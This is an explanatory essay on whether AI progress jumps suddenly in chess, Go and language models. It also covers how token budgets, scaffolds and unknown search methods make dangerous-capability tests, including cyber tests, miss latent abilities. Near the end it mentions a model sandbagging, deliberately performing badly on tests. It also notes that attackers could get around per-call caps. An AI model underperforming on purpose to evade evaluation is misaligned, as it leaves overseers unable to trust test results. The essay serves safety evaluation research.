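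Whether these gains were sudden depends on what the researcher measures, when the earlier trend starts, and whether hardware and spending stay the same. AI Impacts researchers used their judgement to decide when each trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. They called a jump robust only if it clearly broke an established trend, because sparse or noisy data can make an ordinary result look like a jump.

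### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated chess programs from 1984 to 2023 by playing them against one another on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the top rating at the end of each year. It found no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The only jump that stood out was in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points, from 2,935 to 3,238, equal to about four years of progress.

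In the same year, the SSDF moved some programs to a faster computer, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. The size of the jump therefore depends on how we account for the new hardware, as well as where we start the trend line.

| How the 2008 jump is calculated | Gain | Earlier rate per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend from 1984 | 303 | 57 | 4.3 years |
| Trend from 2002 | 303 | 35 | 7.6 years |
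| Trend from 1984, less 120 points for hardware | 183 | 57 | 2.2 years |

Stockfish's neural network arrived in 2020, after AI Impacts' series ended, but extending the SSDF series shows no jump. The top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, from 3,529 to 3,573, slightly less than the average of 54 points a year since 1984. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) shows Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, only 18 points above Stockfish 11, well within the margin of error. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) has a version of Leela in first place with 3,610, so by this measure the best programs had gained only about 24 points a year since the end of 2019.

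Computer Chess Index (2026) shows a different pattern. It rates successive versions of Stockfish on a single processor, so none of the gains come from better hardware. The table compares the rates of progress before and after Stockfish added its neural network.

| Time for each player | Points per year, Stockfish 8 to 11 | Gain from 11 to 12 | Discontinuity | Points per year, Stockfish 12 to 18 |
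|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, plus 0.08 per move | 39 | 168 | 3.7 years | 42 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | 32 | 105 | 2.6 years | 26 |
| 144 seconds, plus 1.12 per move | 41 | 90 | 1.6 years | 25 |

On fixed hardware, the neural network gave Stockfish a gain equal to two to four years of progress. Afterwards, Stockfish improved at about its old rate in the fastest games and more slowly in longer ones.

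The jump shrinks as the games get longer, probably because more of them are drawn. The SSDF's games were longer still. The same change looks much bigger on a measure that excludes draws. Stockfish's developers expected version 12 to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11.

### Go

In January 2016, after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as a sign that advanced AI might arrive sooner than people expected.

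Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon afterwards that the jump was smaller than it looked. He pointed out that AlphaGo's largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program.

AlphaGo's ratings partly support the point about hardware. Moving from one machine to the 176 GPUs used against Fan Hui added only 250 points, little more than a year's progress. But even the single machine was powerful. When AlphaGo ran one search thread on it instead of 40, its rating fell to about 2,200, only about 270 points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in DeepMind's tournament.

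Other Go programs were also improving quickly by adding neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks within months and reached 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on the Go server KGS. An experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo's lead over these programs was therefore probably smaller than its lead over Crazy Stone.

Some experts' surprise at AlphaGo doesn't show that it broke a trend. They had expected a program to take another decade to reach its level, but Go programs passed the best humans slightly later than a simple extrapolation had predicted. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this forecast as one year too early. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play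 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, which would make the forecast two years too early. Grace also estimates that Go programs took at least 30 years to progress from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play.

The later versions of AlphaGo are stronger evidence of a jump, because they went far beyond the best humans. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo a year. The table applies that rate to DeepMind's ratings, with Crazy Stone's 1,929 as the previous level, which Christiano dated to 2012. If that was still the best level in 2015, less time had passed before AlphaGo, so the jump was larger.

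| Program | Gain over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity from 2012 | Discontinuity from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | 961 | 5 | 2 years | 5 years |
| AlphaGo with 176 GPUs, 2015 | 1,211 | 6 | 3 years | 6 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3,256 | 16 | 11 years | 14 years |

Christiano attributed at least two years of AlphaGo Zero's lead to better hardware during play, and suspected that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top. Even so, his best guess was that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend, twice his first estimate.

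Yudkowsky's figure of a decade was therefore about right for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, but too high for the program he was writing about. Even AlphaGo Zero's lead falls below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if we count the 2015 program as a separate step, because the first step was then about three years ahead of the trend and the second was about eight.

Yudkowsky also worried that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano had first given the gains in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps. He replied that he was using a stone as a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about stones. He also doubted that the earlier programs had reached 5 dan under normal conditions. If they were weaker than their ranks suggested, AlphaGo's jump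 was larger.

We still lack a good data series on Go performance with hardware held fixed. AI Impacts called this a particularly important case to check, as Sempere notes in *Discontinuous Progress*.

### Language models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

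Individual models' scores give an estimate of the initial jump. Before the first reasoning models, the highest score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June 2024. The small model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. The table shows how far each was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at three possible earlier rates of progress.

| Model | At 3 points a year | At 6 points a year | At 8 points a year |
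|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.0 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| o1 | 3.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |

The lowest rate is the average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The middle rate is Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning training, some of which came out after o1. The highest comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which extends the index back to December 2021 but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

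The faster progress that followed mattered more than the initial jump. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the rise from 130 would have taken more than five years, but it took only two. Over many releases, the best models had built up a lead of about three and a half years over the earlier trend, or two years if the earlier rate was 8 points.

The time horizons METR measures have also grown faster in recent years. In January 2026, METR found that they had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The figures may also depend on how many tokens testers allow each model.

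On this measure, the lead over the long-run trend is modest when counted in years. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is about six and a half doublings, which would take 3.5 years at the long-run rate but took 2.7, so Opus 4.5 was roughly ten months ahead. This slightly understates the lead, because the long-run rate already includes the recent models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes.

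### How much of the acceleration came from reasoning?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight possible trends predict scores not used to fit them, on four measures. On the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain.

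The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

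The timing of the acceleration doesn't clearly show that reasoning caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in Epoch's index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, fits two connected lines to METR's data and finds the change in February or March instead. Several models without long written reasoning are on the faster part of that trend. But when the post fitted separate lines to models with and without such reasoning, the difference looked like good evidence that reasoning was responsible.

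The dates vary so much because only a few models set new records in this period. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per task and longer written reasoning at about the same time. Epoch AI points out that dividing the models into two groups doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Even if reasoning models account for the whole acceleration, we can't credit it all to search, because their weights changed too.

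### Theorem proving

Theorem proving doesn't have a good enough series of past results for this calculation. AlphaProof scored more than twice as high on miniF2F as either GPT-f or HyperTree Proof Search, but two earlier results are too few to establish a trend. Their computing budgets are also unknown, and some of the test's problems are faulty.

The mathematics index in Epoch AI's 2026 report has more results, and progress on it accelerated with reasoning models. But it mostly tests whether language models reach the right answer, so it can't show how fast formal provers were improving. A useful series would test successive provers on the same corrected problems with the same amount of computation.

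### What Yudkowsky and Christiano conclude

Yudkowsky argues that a system's abilities can jump even when its parts improve gradually. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little that was new and "yet it broke trends on Go performance". He also says that a system with 19 of 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. In the 2021 discussion, he gave the example of an artificial bacterium. Having 95% of the technology to build one might not produce even 10% of the effect, because the bacterium can't reproduce until the last part works.

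Christiano thinks this happened because very few people had been working on Go. In a neglected field, one well-funded team can make several years of progress at once. As a technology becomes important, more people invest in it, and the easy improvements run out sooner. He describes the difference between their views as "innovation" versus "industry", and expects powerful AI to come from an industry whose growth is increasingly predictable.

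Christiano asked for historical examples, other than nuclear weapons, of the kind of leap Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as they improved. Yudkowsky argued that people who like smooth historical graphs can always find some. World GDP, for example, is smooth because it adds up a huge number of activities, and it could stay smooth while one of them changed completely.

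The cases above fit Christiano's view of initial jumps fairly well. Chess engines had many developers and a long history of testing, and the network gave Stockfish a jump of two to four years. Go had much less investment, and AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead. Language models had by far the most investment, and the first reasoning models were probably less than four years ahead. But three cases can't establish a rule, and "neglected" is hard to define in advance. After any jump, someone can describe the field narrowly enough to say that few people were working on it.

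Language models also show that heavy investment doesn't guarantee a steady trend. A forecast that extended the earlier line on Epoch AI's index would have been two or more years behind actual progress by mid-2026. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a change in method can break a trend, although in this case progress sped up rather than making a single leap.

Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that chess progress would jump a little with Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with DeepMind's programs. The SSDF list shows no second jump, but Stockfish's results on fixed hardware show a modest one when it adopted a neural network.

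Public results can also make gradual progress look sudden. DeepMind announced AlphaGo only after the program had beaten a professional player. Issawiki raises the questions of how many designs DeepMind tried first and how good the second-best one was. If the early versions improved steadily, a graph of DeepMind's internal results would have been much smoother than the public one, though outsiders would still have learned of the progress suddenly.

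### Cases chosen because they worked

AlphaGo, Libratus and o1 became famous because they succeeded, so they can show how large a gain from search can be, but not how often search produces one. If researchers try search on 20 systems and it adds 100 points to five of them and nothing to the rest, the average gain is 25 points, but a history that includes only the five successes would put it at 100.

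AI Impacts' wider study has a similar bias. Across 37 technological trends, its researchers found ten jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, but they had asked for examples of sudden progress and looked for measures likely to show it. AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, so ten in 37 isn't an estimate of how common such jumps are.

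Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method from researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, had the language model GPT-4 propose several partial solutions, judge them and continue from the best. On a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, it raised the success rate from 4% with ordinary written reasoning to 74%. But the researchers had to design the steps and prompts for each task, and the method didn't bring a comparable improvement in general use. Developers had more success training models to explore alternatives in their own reasoning.

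The other attempt was a wave of autonomous agents such as AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023. AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a loop that set goals, took actions and used the results to choose the next step. It attracted a lot of attention, but it often repeated itself or lost track of its goal, and few people found it reliable enough for long tasks. Later agents used the same basic loop with much better models. METR's task-length estimates rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had been the main limitation.

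Some less publicized attempts also failed. Majority voting barely improved GPT-4o's score on AIME, and DeepSeek-AI abandoned tree search while developing R1. Developers have little reason to publish such results, so many more have probably gone unreported.

The table below includes the two disappointing attempts from 2023. In most of the successful cases, some form of search already existed, and the last component added was a better evaluator or a new way of training one. Libratus is the clearest exception. The cases are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem that just adding search to a finished model could cause a sudden leap. However, although most of the basic components were public before the gain appeared, outsiders couldn't use them to predict its size.

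| Case | Component that came last | Size of the jump | Were both components public beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Strong policy and value networks | 2 to 6 years | Tree search and move-predicting networks were; the strong value network wasn't |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Training on the results of its own searches | About 10 years ahead of the old trend, or 8 counted from AlphaGo | Mostly; DeepMind had published AlphaGo's design |
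| Libratus, 2017 | A better method of search during play | No suitable series | Earlier forms of both were; the improved search was new |
| Stockfish 12, 2020 | Neural network evaluator | 2 to 4 years on fixed hardware; none on the SSDF list | Yes; shogi engines already used the network design |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on formal problems | No suitable series | Mostly; earlier provers had combined language models with tree search |
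| o1, 2024 | Training to reason at length | About 1 to 4 years, then a faster trend | The general ideas were; OpenAI's training method wasn't |
| Tree of Thoughts, 2023 | Search over written reasoning | Large on one puzzle; no clear jump in general ability | Yes |
| AutoGPT, 2023 | A loop for planning and acting | No clear jump | Yes |

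## How much do dangerous-capability tests miss when they limit compute?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Testers have to stop each run at some point, so they cap the tokens, time, steps or money a model can use. If the model would have succeeded with a higher cap, the test has missed a latent capability.

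### Why a low score is harder to trust

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, had too few attempts or worked with poor tools.

If a test exaggerates the danger, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but if it understates the danger, the developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection. Low scores in particular have to be accurate, because developers rely on them when deciding to go ahead with a release.

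The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this problem with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer that had decided to add safeguards at 20% would wrongly leave them out if it relied on the smaller test.

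### Larger budgets on ordinary benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) is AISI's most detailed study of the effect. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

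Each model worked in a loop, using tools where the benchmark provided them, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. When its context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model made ten runs at every task. In five, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, or received a partial score on the medical test. In the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

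The table shows how much the average score rose when the compute budget exceeded the largest one commonly used. The last column gives each gain on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
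| TerminalBench | Practical work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget grew by only 37%. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, so a much larger budget might have added several more points, but the increase was too small to show how long the trend would last. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing.

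The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the average gain amounts to 1.4 more problems solved. Newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains was nearly as large as the average gain.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The gain is larger mainly because the July figure compares budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest budgets that other testers use.

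Those budgets vary widely. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, which the researchers converted to between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so many tasks get far less than the maximum. For SWE-Bench Pro, the range was 0.5 million to 16 million tokens. A tester using a budget at the low end could miss a large gain that would show up at the high end.

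Published results often leave out where in this range a test falls. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

None of these five benchmarks directly measures a dangerous capability, and the study did not test for help with biological or chemical weapons. The flat HealthBench result is therefore weak evidence about those dangers, even though weapons work also draws on medical and scientific knowledge.

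### When one correct answer is enough

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, which raises scores. On average, a model's success rate rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam between its first submission and the best level it reached.

Part of that gain depends on knowing when to stop. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain includes credit for answers the model may have later abandoned. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution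 kept it.

The right scoring rule depends on the harm being tested for. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so one success among many failures is enough. Someone who can't safely try out dangerous instructions before following them has no such check, so giving the model credit for one correct answer among many would exaggerate how much it helps them.

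How a test divides its token budget also affects the success rate. The researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, again counting a problem as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten shorter runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, they added only about 3 percentage points, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Short runs helped on those two benchmarks only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needed millions of tokens to make progress.

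### The effect on cyber tests

Cybersecurity is the only dangerous capability that AISI has tested over a wide range of token budgets. Its main suite has 71 tasks, in each of which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it has succeeded. Around 8% of the tasks, or about six, needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. All ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

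A separate test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget.

The earlier study with Irregular found the same pattern. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on its tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its tasks. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The two organisations used different private tasks, which makes the finding more convincing, but they had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.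 They also couldn't separate the models' contribution from the contribution of the software around them.

AISI also estimated the models' time horizons, using a success rate of 80% instead of the more common 50%. Increasing the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the estimated horizons about six or seven times longer. They rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model.

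The larger budget also made progress look faster. At 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. For example, suppose the best model a year ago had a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one, and today's best model has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. Over the year, the horizon has grown eightfold (three doublings) with the small budget and 28-fold (4.8 doublings) with the large one.

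AISI had previously estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests that used 2.5 million tokens per task. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every three months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to use small token budgets. Models tended to lose track of what they had done, fail to recover from mistakes and plan poorly over long tasks, so extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts. Models released since November 2025 recover more often, so they can use those extra tokens to make progress.

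McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on the same tasks, measuring how many tasks each model could solve in at least two separate runs, how often it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks compared, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. They also solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. The number of tokens per solution fell on only four of the six. Newer models therefore gain from a large budget mainly because they can solve harder tasks, and solve them more often, rather than because they use fewer tokens.

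The researchers didn't test why the models improved in this way. Developers may have trained newer models on longer tasks, or the models may have become better at compute extrapolation, which means working productively at lengths beyond those they trained on.

On all five of the ordinary benchmarks, newer models gained less than older models from dividing a budget into separate attempts. They also tended to gain less from repeated submissions on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, partly because their first answer was more often right. A test that gives a new model many short attempts may therefore miss most of its advantage over an older one. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

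A model's score can level off because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little of the test left to complete. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached its limit after relatively few steps, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of them. Both stopped improving before they had used the 100 million tokens allowed. For this kind of test, a low score that has stopped rising is better evidence of inability than the same score when it is still rising.

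### Why the longest tasks are cut off first

A fixed budget doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI looked at 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would take, roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

By this rule, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. If a budget is just enough for two-hour tasks, the model will run out of tokens on nearly every 20-hour task, even if it could have completed some of them. The test will then show a sharp drop in success between the two lengths, which looks like a limit of the model.

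The rule is only approximate, since individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for cyber and software tasks. Because it uses the successful run that took the fewest tokens, it probably understates how many a typical run needs. It also leaves out tasks that no model solved within the token budget, some of which may need far more tokens.

AISI also gives a rougher guide, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. Token use rises much faster with task length in this guide than in the formula, which matters when setting a test's token budget. If a 20-hour task needs 30 million tokens, the formula implies about 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour week, while the rougher guide implies at least a billion. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, gives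 some support to the larger figure. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

### When a test runs out of difficult tasks

Larger budgets help only if the test contains tasks hard enough to need them. METR's time-horizon estimates have run into this limit, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's existing tasks. METR caps the tokens and time for each run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. But if a model solves nearly every task, no budget can show how much more it can do.

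The estimates became very uncertain even before they reached 16 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated rather than measured how long those tasks take people.

In November 2026, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI abilities. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, though the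 newest models came close, at "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Open-ended tasks also make it harder to measure the effect of extra compute. A computer can check thousands of software solutions, so a tester can easily run a model at many compute budgets. If a person has to judge each result, every run adds work. Without a quick check, the model may also gain less from a longer run, as the HealthBench result suggests. A low score on such a task could therefore reflect a real limit, but testers will find that harder to confirm.

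METR's time horizons depend on how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in these human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors are a separate problem from token limits, so the result doesn't contradict AISI's finding that the token budget can change the rate of progress.

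Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of cyber tasks, which Fithian didn't examine separately, AISI's increase from 2 hours to 14 is a substantial gain.

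### Who could afford the larger budgets?

In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for its easier tasks and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. At those prices, almost anyone could afford a single long run. The 30 million tokens needed to complete The Last Ones would have cost less than $40 at the same rate, though the most capable models may cost considerably more per token.

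A tester who runs each of AISI's 71 exercises five times has to pay for 355 runs, or about $3,500 per model at $10 each. The tester has to pay again for each new model and for every other kind of test. These sums are small compared with the cost of developing a model, but they rise quickly for tasks that need a billion tokens.

An attacker can spend a whole budget on one target. Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200 on average. A tester who made five attempts at the same task would have a 77% chance of seeing no successes, and would then record a zero for a task that an attacker could expect to complete by spending about $200.

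Cost per success also shows when a larger budget stops being worthwhile. With a very small budget, hardly any run succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The cost on difficult tasks followed this pattern in both organisations' tests. The budget with the lowest cost per success helps estimate what an attacker with little money would do, but a government determined to enter a particular network might spend far more. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider both low and high budgets important, since low budgets show what is widely accessible and high budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve.

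Falling prices move abilities from the second group to the first. If the price per token fell to a tenth, $60 would buy 500 million tokens instead of 50 million. In AISI's example, success rose from 5% to 30% as the budget grew from 2 million to 50 million tokens, or about 5 percentage points for each doubling. If that trend continued, the same model would reach about 48% at 500 million tokens, still for $60.

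A developer that hosts a model can limit how much customers use it or watch for signs of an attack. It can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. A test of an openly released model therefore has to remain valid at any compute budget people will be able to afford while they still use it.

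## How can a safety test allow for search methods that nobody has tried yet?

A safety test can miss a dangerous capability because the testers gave known search methods too little compute, or because nobody has yet invented the method that would reveal it. Testers can measure what more compute adds by running the known methods with a larger budget. For a method that hasn't been invented, they can only estimate how much it might add, include a safety margin for it, and watch for it after release.

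Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case involving both problems. In its first test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model a scaffold that the original testers didn't have. A scaffold is software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. The new one raised the success rate to 71% in one attempt, and allowing several attempts raised it to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper limit on what a model can do.

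### Measuring what known methods can do

Testers can report a capability curve, which shows performance at several budgets, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't reached the model's limit. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget.

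An attacker can get around a cap on each call to the model by making thousands of calls and using another program to choose among the answers. If anyone can download the model's weights, there is no largest setting to test.

A flat curve can also mislead, because it may show the limit of one search method instead of the limit of the weights. Majority voting with Llama-3, for example, stopped improving even though the model had found a right answer to nearly every problem. Testers can guard against this by plotting the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. That share is the upper limit for any method that only chooses among those attempts, but a method that builds on partial results can exceed it, as FunSearch did by improving its best programs over many rounds.

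Testers could also set a minimum budget and not count failures below it as evidence of safety. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If a capable model would finish within the budget only 10% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 47%. If it would finish 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 9%.

To choose the minimum, testers need to know how much compute a capable model would use, and they can measure this only on tasks that some model has already completed. For longer tasks they have to extrapolate. AISI's two rules for estimating token use differ by a factor of nearly 20 for a task that would take a person a week, so a minimum based on the lower estimate might be far too small.

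### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Testers could skip the longest runs if results at small budgets predicted results at large ones. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) call forecasting especially promising for gains from test-time compute, because scaling laws for those gains are beginning to emerge. They expect gains from new scaffolds to be harder to extrapolate.

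Even a regular curve is hard to predict when success is rare. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who saw 100 failures would have no successes to extrapolate from.

A model's average score may not be enough to forecast how much it will gain from more attempts, because the gain depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 1% of tasks with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it will solve about 63% if all the tasks are equally hard for it, but still only 1% if it always solves the same few. Testers have to try each task many times to tell these cases apart.

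These forecasts also assume that the search method stays the same, so they don't account for new methods. Even with the same method, they can fail if a model loses focus when it works for much longer than it did in training.

### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of tasks. A developer can use it to estimate how well a model might do with better methods, without knowing what those methods are. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this estimate can serve as an upper limit.

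The argument uses a red team, a group that tries to misuse the model under controlled conditions, in place of real attackers. This works if the red team is more capable than the attackers. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably outnumber and outmatch the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model, but not a determined government. The argument also uses a fine-tuned version of the model in place of the original, because the original might be sandbagging (deliberately performing badly in the test).

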